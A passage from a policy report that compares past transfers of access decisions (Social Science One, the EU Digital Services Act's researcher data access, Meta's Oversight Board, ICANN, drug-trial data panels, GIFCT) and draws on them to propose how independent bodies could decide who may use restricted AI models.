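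Facebook blamed a technical error, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*. Persily, no longer co-chair, called it an outrage and said it showed the need for regulation, according to Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*.

In *Addendum to: Research note*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) measured how much the error had affected their own study. They had already shown that the dataset exaggerated the reach of fake news, because it left out links with fewer than 100 public shares and people are more likely to share fake news publicly. In the original data, fake news accounted for 10% of clicks in December 2018, compared with 2.5% in a representative sample from the research company Nielsen. In the corrected data, the figure was 7%. Their main conclusion still held, but the exaggeration was about threefold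 instead of fourfold.

The missing users clicked on fake news less often, so the error had made Facebook look worse than it was, which makes deliberate concealment less likely. The error could still have distorted other studies much more, such as a study of how polarised Americans are, because the data left out the least political half of them.

The commission was supposed to certify that the data were sound, but it had not noticed the error. Giglietto found it because he happened to have a second source to compare the data with. He had also sat on the committee that asked for independent auditors in 2019.

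### Choosing users without controlling supply

Someone who chooses the users of a resource still depends on its owner to supply it, to do so on time, and to supply what was promised. Social Science One could complain when data was missing or late, and its complaints may have helped, since Facebook released data shortly after both the ultimatum and the December statement. But it had no reliable way to detect when the data differed from what Facebook had promised.

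The same could happen with a restricted AI model. If an outside panel admitted the hypothetical Lisbon firm, the developer could still take months to open the account, or could supply a version that refused most of the firm's requests. The Daybreak Blue model refused most advanced requests in OpenAI's own tests. The firm would notice a refusal, but it might not know that a competitor was getting a better version.

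Drug companies that use review panels also control the supply of data. Johnson & Johnson, for example, still prepares the data that the YODA Project approves for release. This control was a bigger problem at Facebook because the promised dataset did not exist when the academics began choosing researchers, and nobody had agreed what privacy law allowed.

Companies can also withdraw access they grant voluntarily. X ended its free research interface in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). By then the European Union had passed a law that gave researchers a right to platform data.

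### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act is the EU's main law on online platforms. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Article 40 makes these services give researchers data about "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections. *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) describes this access as the first legal right of its kind.

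Researchers can request platform data by two routes. For data that are already public, such as open posts, they apply directly to the platform. For internal data, such as records of what users saw or which posts moderators removed, a national regulator vets the researchers and then sends the platform a "reasoned request", which the platform must fulfil. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which took effect on 29 October 2025, sets out the details of the second route.

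Suppose a Dutch university team wants internal data from TikTok, whose European base is in Ireland. The team can apply to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, or to the Dutch regulator, which forwards the application. The Irish regulator decides either way. The researchers must belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the project, disclose their funding, show that they need the data and can keep it secure, and promise to publish the results free of charge.

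| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or refuse the application, with reasons | Regulator | 80 working days, longer if justified |
| Ask for changes to an approved request | Platform | 15 days |
| Decide on those changes | Regulator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
| Agree on a mediator and begin | Platform and regulator | 20 working days |
| Finish the mediation | Platform and regulator | 40 working days |

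A platform that used every step could delay a request for nearly eight months after the application, even without an extension or a lawsuit. But it can object only on the grounds that it does not have the data or that sharing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, such as trade secrets. When it objects, it must propose another way to meet the request. Commercial concerns may justify tighter security but do not automatically justify a refusal. The regulator can decline mediation, and its decision stands if mediation fails.

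These rules address several of the problems at Social Science One. The regulator sets the delivery date and decides whether researchers get the data by download or in a secure workspace. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but researchers can also request unlisted data. Platforms must supply codebooks and records of changes, and cannot restrict the use of standard software unless the request provides for it. Good documentation might have helped researchers notice that half of a country's users were missing from the data. But the regulation does not require anyone to audit each dataset, so researchers may still need a second source to catch errors.

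Researchers whose applications are refused get less help than platforms do. The regulator must give them reasons, but they cannot use mediation under the regulation, so they have to apply again or challenge the decision under national law.

### The first results

One team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the online portal opened, and described the outcome in DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). The Irish regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of seven conditions. Among other things, the team had not proved that its members qualified as vetted researchers, or shown clearly enough that they were independent and could protect the data. Two of the members had taken part in a pilot for the new system and the application still failed, so the guidance probably needed improvement.

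Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter (2026) reported the next day, in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, that no researcher had yet obtained any internal data, though an official said regulators were getting closer to granting access. Seven months is too short to judge the system, particularly when the first decision alone can take four months. So far, though, regulators have delayed researchers more than the platforms have.

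The route to public data, where the platforms decide who qualifies, has a longer record. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) quotes a Commission finding that X accepted only 4.7% of requests. The low rate alone does not prove that X was unfair, since some applicants may not have qualified. But the Commission concluded that X had made access unduly difficult, and in December 2025 fined it €120 million for this and two other breaches of the act.

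Researchers can also go to court themselves. On 17 February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give the non-profit Democracy Reporting International free access to public data until the end of June, so that it could study risks to the Hungarian election. The court confirmed that researchers can enforce their right to such data in the country where they are based. The non-profit had lost an earlier case over the German election because it waited too long to sue.

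On 15 July the Commission accepted X's plan to process eligible researchers' applications faster, give them free access to its data interface and let them collect public data. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, welcomed the plan but noted that the Commission had disclosed little about how X would vet applicants, and suspected that X might only want to avoid daily penalties. X had not given anyone direct access in the applications that one group of researchers had tracked.

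The Commission has since designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, which must meet extra duties by January 2027, according to Lupa.cz's *Evropská komise bude přísněji dohlížet na ChatGPT, Reddit a Roblox*. Article 40 entitles vetted researchers to data about such a service, but letting them use a restricted model would require a separate legal duty.

### What Meta gave the Oversight Board

The Oversight Board reviews decisions to remove or keep posts on Meta's services. Users can appeal to it after exhausting Meta's own procedure, and Meta can also refer cases. Under the board's charter, Meta must carry out a ruling on a post unless doing so could break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must respond to publicly but may reject.

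In a case from Cambodia, Meta followed the Oversight Board's order but not its recommendation. In January 2023 the prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his political opponents with violence in a video on Facebook. Meta left the video up because it considered it newsworthy. In June the board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts.

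Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, to which it committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. The trustees approve the board's budget and can remove a member for breaking the board's code of conduct, but not for a ruling that Meta dislikes. This protects the board much better than yearly contributions would, but only until the money runs out and Meta can decide whether to give more.

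Meta chose the board's first co-chairs, and together they selected the other early members. The board now has the main role in choosing new members, whom the trustees appoint. The charter can change only if Meta, a majority of the board and a majority of the trustees agree, so Meta alone cannot rewrite it to take back the board's powers. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has accepted a comparable limit on its access rules.

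The board hears very few cases. In 2023 users submitted nearly 400,000 appeals and it issued 53 decisions, so it matters more to most users as a source of policy advice than as a court. By the end of 2025 it had made more than 300 recommendations, and by the board's own count Meta had made progress on about three quarters of them. That is a high share for advice Meta was free to ignore, but the count treats a small change of wording the same as a major reform.

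Meta still controls much of the information the board needs. In 2021 the board complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming about "cross-check", a system that gave posts by prominent users extra review before Meta removed them. Facebook had not mentioned the system when it referred its suspension of Donald Trump to the board, so members could not ask good questions about it because they did not know it was relevant.

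Meta also kept the right to write its content rules and decide how its algorithms rank posts. In January 2025 it ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. In April the board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily. The board could still overrule Meta on individual posts under the new rules, but it could not restore the old ones.

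## What the transfers have in common and where they differ

Owners who gave up some control usually handed over decisions about individual requests and kept the resource itself. ICANN is the only case in which a wider community gained the power to remove the directors of the organisation that runs the resource. In the three AI cases, no independent body has taken over any access decision.

### Who decides what in the seven cases

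| Case | Sets criteria | Admits users | Controls supply | Hears appeals | Pays | Can change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes | Developer | Developer, with US government involvement in Anthropic's top tier | Developer | Nobody outside the developer, under the published rules | Users, with some credits from developers | Developer |
| US government's role | Officials, in an unpublished framework | Officials and developers, for some models | Developer, subject to export controls | No appeal published | Taxpayers | The administration |
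| Planned standards body (SAFA) | Developers | Developers | Developers | No panel reported | Unknown | Unknown |
| Internet naming (ICANN) | Community groups and the board | ICANN, through contracts with registries and registrars | ICANN's subsidiary and Verisign, for the root zone | Outside reviewers | Mainly registries and registrars, through fees | The board, with community approval for fundamental bylaws |
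| Drug trial data | Panels and companies; Yale for Johnson & Johnson | A panel after company checks; Yale for Johnson & Johnson | Companies | No appeal at CSDR or in Vivli's charter | Mostly companies | Companies, for their own conditions; Yale, for its criteria |
| Counter-terrorism database (GIFCT) | The Forum, which companies govern | Staff, members and the board | Member companies | No appeal published | Mostly member companies | The board |
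| Facebook's research data and Oversight Board | Academics, on topics agreed with Facebook | Academics | Facebook | The Oversight Board, for posts only | Foundations for the research; Meta for the board | Meta, the board and its trustees together, for the board's charter |

Seven cases are too few to establish a general rule. The four from other fields are also a biased sample, because in each of them somebody tried to transfer power. They cannot show how often an owner under similar pressure gave up nothing. The cases are also not all independent, since Google, Microsoft and Meta were each involved in more than one.

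The stakes also differ, because a careless decision about trial data would not give an attacker working code. Research on other bodies only partly makes up for these differences. *Multistakeholderism Filling the Global Governance Gap*, a review of the academic and policy literature, found notable gaps, including a lack of broad syntheses.

### What caused power to move

Outside pressure with a deadline best explains the ICANN transfer. ICANN needed the community's support to become independent, and it still needed that support when the target date slipped by about a year. The foundations behind Facebook's research project also set a deadline, but they had little leverage over Facebook, and only part of the data arrived in time.

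People who apply pressure also tend to get what they ask for. After the Christchurch attack, governments mainly wanted violent videos to stop spreading, so GIFCT's founders could make it a separate organisation without giving outsiders votes.

Some owners lost very little by giving up power, or gained from it. The US government gave up mostly clerical work at ICANN, and Anthropic stood to benefit from wider use of the protocol it donated. Meta's Oversight Board is a partial exception, because Meta pays for a body that can overrule it, but Meta could also let the board take some of the blame for unpopular decisions about posts. By contrast, the developers' cyber programmes bring in revenue, and neither company has given up deciding who can use them.

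Some transfers went faster because a body was already prepared to take over. At ICANN, the numbers and protocol communities settled their plans more easily than the names community, which had to design new institutions. Yale had been running its data project for about three years when Johnson & Johnson joined. But having a body ready did not make owners give up control. GIFCT has had an advisory committee for years without giving it a vote, and the academics working with Facebook were ready to choose researchers long before there was a full dataset to offer them.

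Law has moved power even when an owner resisted. A Berlin court made X give researchers data, and the US Commerce Department used a single letter to take control of who could use Mythos 5. A new law is not always necessary, since ICANN and the drug companies changed their arrangements without one. Law also tends to give power to public authorities, and neither the European data rules nor the American export controls gave users a vote.

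The size of the owner's stake seems to explain the differences between the transfers better than the other causes do. The US government could hand over its whole role in internet naming because it was not selling anything. Facebook and the drug companies, which had valuable data and risked blame for leaks, let outsiders choose some users but kept control of supply. Developers of restricted models are more like Facebook and the drug companies, so they would probably need strong pressure or a legal duty before they gave up more than the choice of some users.

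### Which safeguards changed decisions

This ranking orders the yardstick's eight features by the evidence that each one changed decisions, from strongest to weakest. It does not rank their importance, since a feature may matter a great deal and still be untested.

1. Appeal to someone else: Meta removed the Cambodian prime minister's video when the Oversight Board ordered it to, but rejected the board's advice to suspend his accounts. The company, the board and the video were the same, so the binding order probably made the difference.
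2. Outside audit: scrutiny worked when the person examining the records could act on them, as when the Securities and Exchange Commission forced changes at the brokers' association that ran Nasdaq. This is evidence for a powerful investigator more than for routine audits. None of the seven cases has a published, regular outside audit of admissions. Without an audit, Facebook's missing-user error lasted about two years.
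3. Protection against unilateral rule changes: ICANN's community can block changes to fundamental bylaws, but the board postponed its accountability reviews through a standard one, so the protection covers only the rules that someone thought to include.
4. Seats with votes: ICANN's community won its powers when it could withhold its support, but its users' committee has since failed to find enough allies to challenge the board. GIFCT's elected companies can vote but cannot outvote the founders.
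5. Funding that nobody can withdraw at will: Meta's trust protects the Oversight Board's current budget, but there is no public record of Meta trying to cut that budget over a ruling. At Social Science One, independent money protected the choice of researchers and did little to speed up the data.
6. Reasons for decisions: the Irish regulator told the team that wanted TikTok data which conditions it had failed, so the team knew what to fix. Vivli publishes companies' reasons too, but a refused researcher has nobody to take them to.
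7. Published criteria: these help applicants prepare, but none of the cases offers a clear example of an owner admitting someone because its own criteria left it no choice.
8. Conflict-of-interest rules: GIFCT has detailed rules for its advisers, who have no vote, while the companies they advise hold every vote. The rules may improve the advice but have done more for appearances than for decisions.

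The lower items still support the higher ones. An applicant can hardly appeal against a refusal without knowing the criteria or the reason.

Appearances can also affect whether people accept a decision. *Institutional sources of legitimacy in multistakeholder global governance at ICANN* (Jongen and Scholte, 2024) reports a survey of 467 participants. It found that many of ICANN's institutional features, though not all, were associated with belief in its authority, and that people's circumstances also mattered. The survey measured beliefs, so it cannot show whether any feature improved ICANN's decisions.

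### Three outcomes

GIFCT is legally separate from its founders, but they still control it because they hold most of the votes. SAFA would be in the same position if its founding companies controlled its board.

The drug companies and Facebook let outsiders decide which researchers to approve, but those researchers still depended on the companies to supply the data.

ICANN's community received the power to block changes to fundamental rules and remove directors, which is a stronger transfer than delegating decisions. Meta's Oversight Board falls between the two, because Meta cannot rewrite the board's charter alone but still writes the content rules and has its own directors.

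Suppose an outside panel approved the hypothetical Lisbon firm and the developer objected. If the panel belonged to a separate organisation that developers controlled, those developers could change the panel's rules before the next application. If the developer had delegated only the decision to admit applicants, the approval would stand, but the firm might wait months for a working account. If users and others had powers like those of ICANN's community, they could block a change to the panel's basic rules, or join in removing directors who ignored its decisions.

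One outcome does not naturally lead to the next. ICANN had been a separate non-profit for 18 years before its community gained power over the board as a result of the US government ending its oversight.

### Evidence from 40 other initiatives

Many companies have joined multi-stakeholder initiatives that set standards for their conduct. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) examined 40 international initiatives, including the Forest Stewardship Council, Fairtrade International and the Global Network Initiative, which deals with government demands for censorship and internet users' data. About two thirds worked in farming, forestry, fishing, mining or energy. The initiatives mostly regulated how companies treat workers and communities, so they provide better evidence about whether companies share power than about how to choose users.

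MSI Integrity began as a project at Harvard Law School in 2010. Over the next decade its researchers interviewed hundreds of people, observed meetings and analysed more than 1,500 pages of the initiatives' rules. They also reviewed other research and asked experts to check their conclusions (MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose Press Kit FAQ*). They invited all 40 initiatives to correct the data, but only 21 responded (MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-For-Purpose Datasets*). This method is better at showing what the rules allow than what companies would have done without the initiatives.

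MSI Integrity concluded that the initiatives were useful for learning and building trust but were "not effective tools for holding corporations accountable". Of those that disclosed who sat on their main governing body, 98% included both companies and civil society groups, but only 13% included people affected by the companies' conduct, and none gave those people a majority. An earlier report, the Kenan Institute for Ethics' *The New Regulators* (2018), found that almost half of the initiatives gave too many seats to a single group.

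Complaints procedures were weak as well. Almost a third of the initiatives had none, and only seven of the 27 that had one published the outcomes of specific complaints. Eighteen could discipline members, but a member that did not want to fix a problem could leave. Companies had kept enough control that an initiative worked when its members wanted to change but could do little otherwise, a weakness GIFCT shares.

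Several initiatives objected to the study. The Fair Labor Association's *Statement on the Not Fit-For-Purpose report* rejected the "faulty premise" that such bodies are a permanent substitute for government. This partly misses the point, because MSI Integrity was arguing that governments should not treat them as a substitute. Bennett Freeman, who had helped found or govern four of the initiatives, also wrote that they were meant to supplement governments. In *Rethinking MSIs*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, he defended their procedures for checking on companies but conceded that a direct benefit is hard to demonstrate.

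ISEAL, an association of standards bodies, had a better objection. Its *Response to MSI Integrity report* complained that the study played down important differences between initiatives. A general verdict on 40 bodies could easily hide a few that work. The response also pointed to a website with more than 700 studies of sustainability standards and similar schemes, though that number doesn't show how many found a benefit.

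The Forest Stewardship Council may be one of them. *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC* (Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues, 2024) used nearly 1.3 million photographs from automatic cameras to compared seven certified logging areas in Gabon and the Republic of Congo with seven similar uncertified ones. The researchers estimated that the cameras encountered mammals 1.5 times as often in the certified areas, and mammals over 100 kilograms, which hunters tend to prefer, 2.7 times as often. They also found fewer signs of hunting there.

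Certified companies must close old logging roads, patrol for poachers and pass yearly outside inspections. The study could not separate the effects of these measures, and companies that seek certification may already have managed their forests better. It compared certified forests with uncertified ones, so it cannot show whether the council's mix of voters made any difference.

*Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024) gives firmer evidence about enforcement, from a randomised trial. In the trial, 29 clothing companies agreed to make suppliers in Bangladesh follow a law that requires safety committees of workers and managers. The 2020 version of the paper reported results from 84 factories, 41 of which faced the extra enforcement. Those 41 complied better with the law and improved on measures of safety, without a significant loss of efficiency. But the gains came from well-managed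 factories. In badly managed ones, neither compliance nor safety improved, and workers became less satisfied with their jobs.

*A qualitative analysis of multistakeholder initiatives in the global food system* (Van der Akker, 2024) cites case studies in which multi-stakeholder approaches produced unambitious, voluntary measures that companies followed inconsistently. The logging areas and clothing factories, by contrast, had specific requirements, and outsiders checked that companies met them. Those checks may explain the better results as much as board membership does.

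### Representation, speed and acceptance

People may accept a decision they dislike if someone who shares their interests helped make it. *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN* (Jongen and Scholte, 2021) found some support for this. In 2018 and 2019, Jongen and Scholte asked 529 people active in internet governance how much confidence they had in ICANN, on a scale from 0 to 4. Board members averaged 3.00, participants from the wider community 2.45, and informed outsiders 2.18.

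Groups with less influence were at least as confident as those with more. Participants from governments, which have a secondary role at ICANN, averaged 2.58, compared with 2.45 for the domain name industry. Participants from Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa were at least as confident as those from Europe and North America, perhaps partly because ICANN has spent heavily on helping under-represented regions take part. But people who distrust ICANN may never have joined or may already have left, so the survey cannot prove that participating made people more confident.

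Wide representation slows decisions because each group needs time to consult its members, and a group that opposes a change can use the procedure to delay it. MSI Integrity found that civil society groups often needed a majority or a consensus to win reforms, while delays used up their limited money. Short deadlines, however, can leave groups no time to agree on a position, as happened to ICANN's registrars with the users' committee's 2026 petition.

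Representation is not always the cause of delay. Researchers waited months for data through CSDR, even though its small expert panel has no voting seats for applicants.

A body can also gain acceptance from one audience and lose it with another. In a second survey, Jongen, Scholte and other researchers questioned 860 political and social leaders in six countries and in international organisations. On a scale from 0 to 3, average confidence in ICANN was 1.93 in the United States, 1.29 in South Africa and 1.27 in the Philippines. It was surprisingly high in Russia, at 1.91, though more than half of the Russians gave no opinion. About half of all respondents gave none, so much of ICANN's potential audience had not formed a view of it.

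The 2016 transfer divided opinion for a similar reason. Replacing American oversight made ICANN more acceptable to people abroad who objected to one government's special role, but less acceptable to American critics such as Senator Cruz.

Access to restricted AI models creates the same conflict. American officials may trust a programme more if they can check its users against classified intelligence. A foreign utility has good reason to trust it less, because those officials are not accountable to the utility. Giving foreign users votes might reassure the utility but make the officials less willing to share intelligence.

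The European Union has an advantage here because its member countries share a legislature. When the Irish regulator rules on a Dutch university's request for data, it applies a law that the European Parliament, elected by voters in both countries, helped to pass. The United States shares no legislature with the foreign customers of its AI companies.

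## What a transfer of AI access decisions would require

A developer can publish its refusal figures without anyone's permission. Giving decisions about access to an independent institution would require contracts with several developers and probably, eventually, a law, because whoever runs a model can stop supplying it. Most proposals for outside control of frontier AI cover how companies train, test and release models, but leave open who may use a restricted one.

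### Proposals about access and proposals about release

One response to Project Glasswing set four conditions. Developers should justify their choice of users against criteria written by an outside body. An independent body with democratic backing should regulate those choices. No single developer should decide alone who gets the most advanced capabilities. The fourth condition, which is mainly about release, is that a public AI security institute should always have access to the most advanced models and a regulator should be able to keep those models from the public until defences catch up.

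These conditions rest on the argument that any rule for choosing users soon becomes political. A developer that wanted to favour democracies would have to decide which states count, whom to supply when two governments claim the same country, and when to cut off an ally whose elections are no longer fair. A rule of "defenders first" raises a similar problem, because an American company may think first of firms that protect American consumers. This is a good reason to doubt a developer's mandate to make these decisions. An outside body could give the people affected a say in them, but the argument does not show that it would decide any better.

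*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes a more detailed design for user access, in which regulating bodies would decide who may download or use AI systems under a three-tier system. Anyone could use a small teaching model anonymously, researchers would register to use stronger models, and only vetted organisations could use frontier systems, on servers that log their activity.

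Toh and Jain rate each system from 1 to 3 on its capability, its autonomy, the harm possible in its field, and its purpose and safety record. The highest rating sets the system's tier, so a system rated 2 for capability but 3 for possible harm, because it runs a power grid, belongs in tier 3. They also rate breadth of access from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anonymous download). Access must stay below a limit that falls as the risks increase and rises with demonstrated safety.

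They define that limit as the broadest access that keeps the expected risk within a tolerance set by the regulating body. Their model explains why entry should be stricter for some systems than for others, but it does not specify how to calculate the risk or how to choose between two applicants. They recommend that an independent evaluation body certify the tiers, and acknowledge that the scheme would concentrate capability among fewer actors and depend on evaluation methods that are still at an early stage.

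In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, Stauffacher (2026) treats access to AI as part of an international bargain. He argues that most countries will reject binding rules on extreme risks if the countries that already have the technology seem to be keeping it from others. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty offered peaceful technology in return for restraint, but many people in the Global South think the nuclear powers delivered less than they promised. Stauffacher therefore wants AI access to be "real, funded, and early". He means open models and shared computing centres, but a government could use the same reasoning to ask for places in a restricted programme.

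Lewis Ho and colleagues had gone further in 2023, describing a possible Frontier AI Collaborative, an international public-private partnership that would develop or acquire advanced AI and distribute access to it. The partnership could control the supply by building its own models, but this would be enormously expensive. If it bought access instead, it would depend on the same developers as everyone else.

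*Who Can Say No?* deals with training and release. It recommends starting with publication, which one developer can do alone, then a contract that lets an outsider stop a release, and then a law. Transfers of access decisions could follow the same steps. Three of the paper's four authors disclose an interest, since they work on tools for reviewing decisions.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines federal legislation based on five principles, including testing and auditing. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), government agencies or independent organisations they license would test models, and a regulator could ban the release of a dangerous one. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, adds that the government could block a model only through "a defined administrative process". That process would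 protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but it would give a hospital no way to challenge a developer's refusal of access.

### A transfer in five stages

The table sets out one possible sequence. Developers and governments continue to set the threshold for restricting a model throughout, because a body that vets users does not need to measure how dangerous a model is.

| Stage | Decision right that moves | Who must agree | What would show that it worked |
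|---|---|---|---|
| Publish criteria and refusal figures | None, but the developer accepts a duty to report | The developer | Outsiders can compare refusal rates by country, sector and size |
| Send appeals to an outside panel | Appeal | Each developer and the panel | Developers open accounts they had refused, by the deadline |
| Give admission to an independent body | Eligibility criteria, individual admission and lasting suspensions | Several developers, the body and the cloud companies that deliver access | Approved users get the same model as customers the developer would have chosen |
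| Protect the body's funding and rules | Amendment of the rules | Developers, users and the other groups with votes | The body rules against a large funder and keeps its budget |
| Add a legal duty to supply | Part of price and conditions of use, and the freedom to refuse approved users | Lawmakers | A regulator or court makes an unwilling developer open an account |

Useful refusal figures would cover applications, approvals, suspensions and waiting times, with the main reason for each refusal. If a developer refused 40% of small foreign firms and 10% of large American ones, researchers and journalists would know where to look for bias, though the gap would not prove it, since small firms may have weaker paperwork. Impostors could use published criteria to forge the right documents. A developer can limit that risk by publishing the kinds of proof it accepts and keeping its fraud checks secret.

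An outside appeal panel would need the developer's file on the applicant, the power to reverse the developer's decision, and a deadline for the developer to comply. Urgent suspensions would take effect before any appeal. Outsiders would need to read the panel's reasons, because if it upheld every refusal, they couldn't otherwise tell whether the developer was making good decisions or the panel was too timid.

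Before a developer handed over decisions about who gets access, the developer and the independent body could each judge the same 500 applications without seeing the other's answers. Their disagreements would show whether the body was careless or the developer was rejecting sound applicants. After the transfer, the body could place test accounts among ordinary users and send the model a fixed set of legitimate requests. If the model refused these requests more often from the test accounts than from the developer's favoured customers, the developer would be giving ordinary users a weaker version.

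*Who Can Say No?* suggests that a supervisor be able to order a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend. Access contracts could similarly let developers suspend a user for 72 hours, with only the independent body able to extend the suspension. The paper also proposes that the stronger commitments take effect only once a set number of developers have signed, so that the first to sign are not at a disadvantage.

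The paper also includes a term sheet for a small independent body that would judge what AI companies publish about their controls. Several of its terms would suit an access body. Members would serve three-year terms, and only their fellow members could remove them. Contributors would commit two years of funding before the body published its first judgement, and no contributor could supply more than 20% of the money. The body would therefore need at least five contributors, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could not fund it without others, such as cloud companies, insurers, foundations or governments.

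A multi-stakeholder institution would need more than a panel of independent experts. Users, civil society, governments and companies would need votes on the rules, while the experts would decide individual cases without instructions from any of them. Users should settle these voting rights before the body starts granting access, because a developer that wants credit for a transfer has a reason to make concessions before it happens, much as ICANN did while it still needed its community's support.

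The legal duty to supply is the hardest stage to reach. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate after the November 2026 elections. A standalone bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even a united Democratic party would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects the parties to agree most easily on measures already popular in both, such as protecting models from Chinese theft. Making American companies serve foreign hospitals would probably attract fewer votes.

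A duty to supply could also lead developers to offer the model to nobody. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by applying the duty only while a developer offers the same version to similar users, and by letting the developer charge approved users the same price as those customers. Without a rule on price, a developer could accept every approval and then set a fee that small organisations could not pay.

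### What the new laws create

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on the outside examination of AI on 9 September 2026. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set rules for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must also set procedures for suspending them, for example over conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. An auditor may accept payment from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

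The law does not require developers to hire such an auditor, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary. An earlier version would have created a standards and safety commission, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the enacted text leaves it out. The other law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports.

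SB 813 gives its auditors no power to admit users or hear their appeals, and CIO Dive's account of AB 1405 mentions no such power. The auditors would examine AI systems, whereas an access body has to check people and organisations. California's rules on payment, conflicts of interest and loss of designation could be a model for accrediting companies that verify applicants. Lawmakers would also have to require that users be represented, because the working groups under SB 813 must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies but need not include anyone who has applied for access.

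In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license similar organisations. According to the opinion piece *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier, which would judge whether the developer's safety framework keeps the risk of catastrophe acceptably low. The verifiers would have no role in choosing users. The sponsors introduced the bill in July, and as of November none of the main federal proposals had become law.

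According to the same article, a shortage of assessors can have the same effect as a ban. If only three firms qualify and each appointment takes nine months, a new company may run out of money before anyone examines its model. An access body with too few reviewers would shut out applicants in the same way.

### How many reviewers it would take

Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need advanced cyber tools. If 200,000 of them applied in a year and a reviewer spent four hours checking each applicant's identity, purpose and security, the reviews would take 800,000 hours. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is a year's work for about 444 people, or more than 63 years' work for a full-time panel of seven.

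The four hours per application are an assumption. At one hour, the body would need 111 reviewers, and at ten hours it would need 1,111. Even 111 is far more reviewers than an expert panel has. CSDR, the platform for drug trial data, received only 757 requests in about eleven years.

The panel would therefore write the rules, accredit verifiers and hear appeals, and the verifiers would handle routine cases. A verifier in the applicant's own country can read the local company register and phone the right ministry. This work also doesn't require many AI researchers, who are hard to hire. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*).

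Appeals would be manageable if few refused applicants used them. If verifiers refuse 10% of the 200,000 and a tenth of those appeal, there would be 2,000 appeals. At six hours each for one panel member, they would take 12,000 hours, or just under seven full-time jobs. If half of the refused applicants appealed, the body would need 33 full-time members. It could avoid much of this work by letting staff correct simple errors, such as a missing document, before a case reached the panel.

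Verifiers would also need supervision, because a verifier that depends on applicants for business has a reason to approve too many of them, while depending on developers would give it a reason to refuse too many. Paying verifiers the same fee whether they approve or refuse would help. The body could also repeat 2% of the reviews and withdraw accreditation from verifiers whose decisions were often wrong. Repeating those reviews would take 16,000 hours, or about nine staff.

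At an assumed $100 an hour, the first round of reviews would cost $80 million, or $400 per application. A bank could easily afford that fee, but a volunteer who maintains open-source software might not pay it, so developers or other funders should cover it for volunteers.

### If the developer withdraws the model

A contract with a developer is least reliable when the developer most wants to get out of it. *Who Can Say No?* acknowledges that a developer facing a costly decision could withdraw, restructure or move the work to a country the contract does not reach. An access body would have the same weakness, because the developer could leave the scheme even after the body had approved many hospitals.

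The best way to discourage developers from leaving the arrangement is to make leaving slow and expensive. A contract could require a departing developer to give a year's notice, keep serving approved users during that year, and help pay to move them to another supplier. Cloud companies and large customers could also refuse to deal with developers that left. These measures would not stop a company that was willing to accept the delay and expense, which is why the last step in the sequence is a law.

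The contract should define the model by its capabilities. If it named a single model, the developer could leave the body's users on that model and decide alone who may use its successor. A successor can come quickly, as when Anthropic released Mythos 5 only two months after it announced Mythos Preview. Developers should remain free to shut a model down for everyone in an emergency, since that does not favour one user over another.

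### Antitrust law

American antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to do together, and the Supreme Court has applied it to private safety standards. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a manufacturer of gas burners complained that a trade association had twice refused its product a seal of approval. It alleged that some of its competitors belonged to the association and that utilities refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. The Court did not decide whether the allegations were true, but it let the case proceed because an agreement to refuse gas for such burners would break the law.

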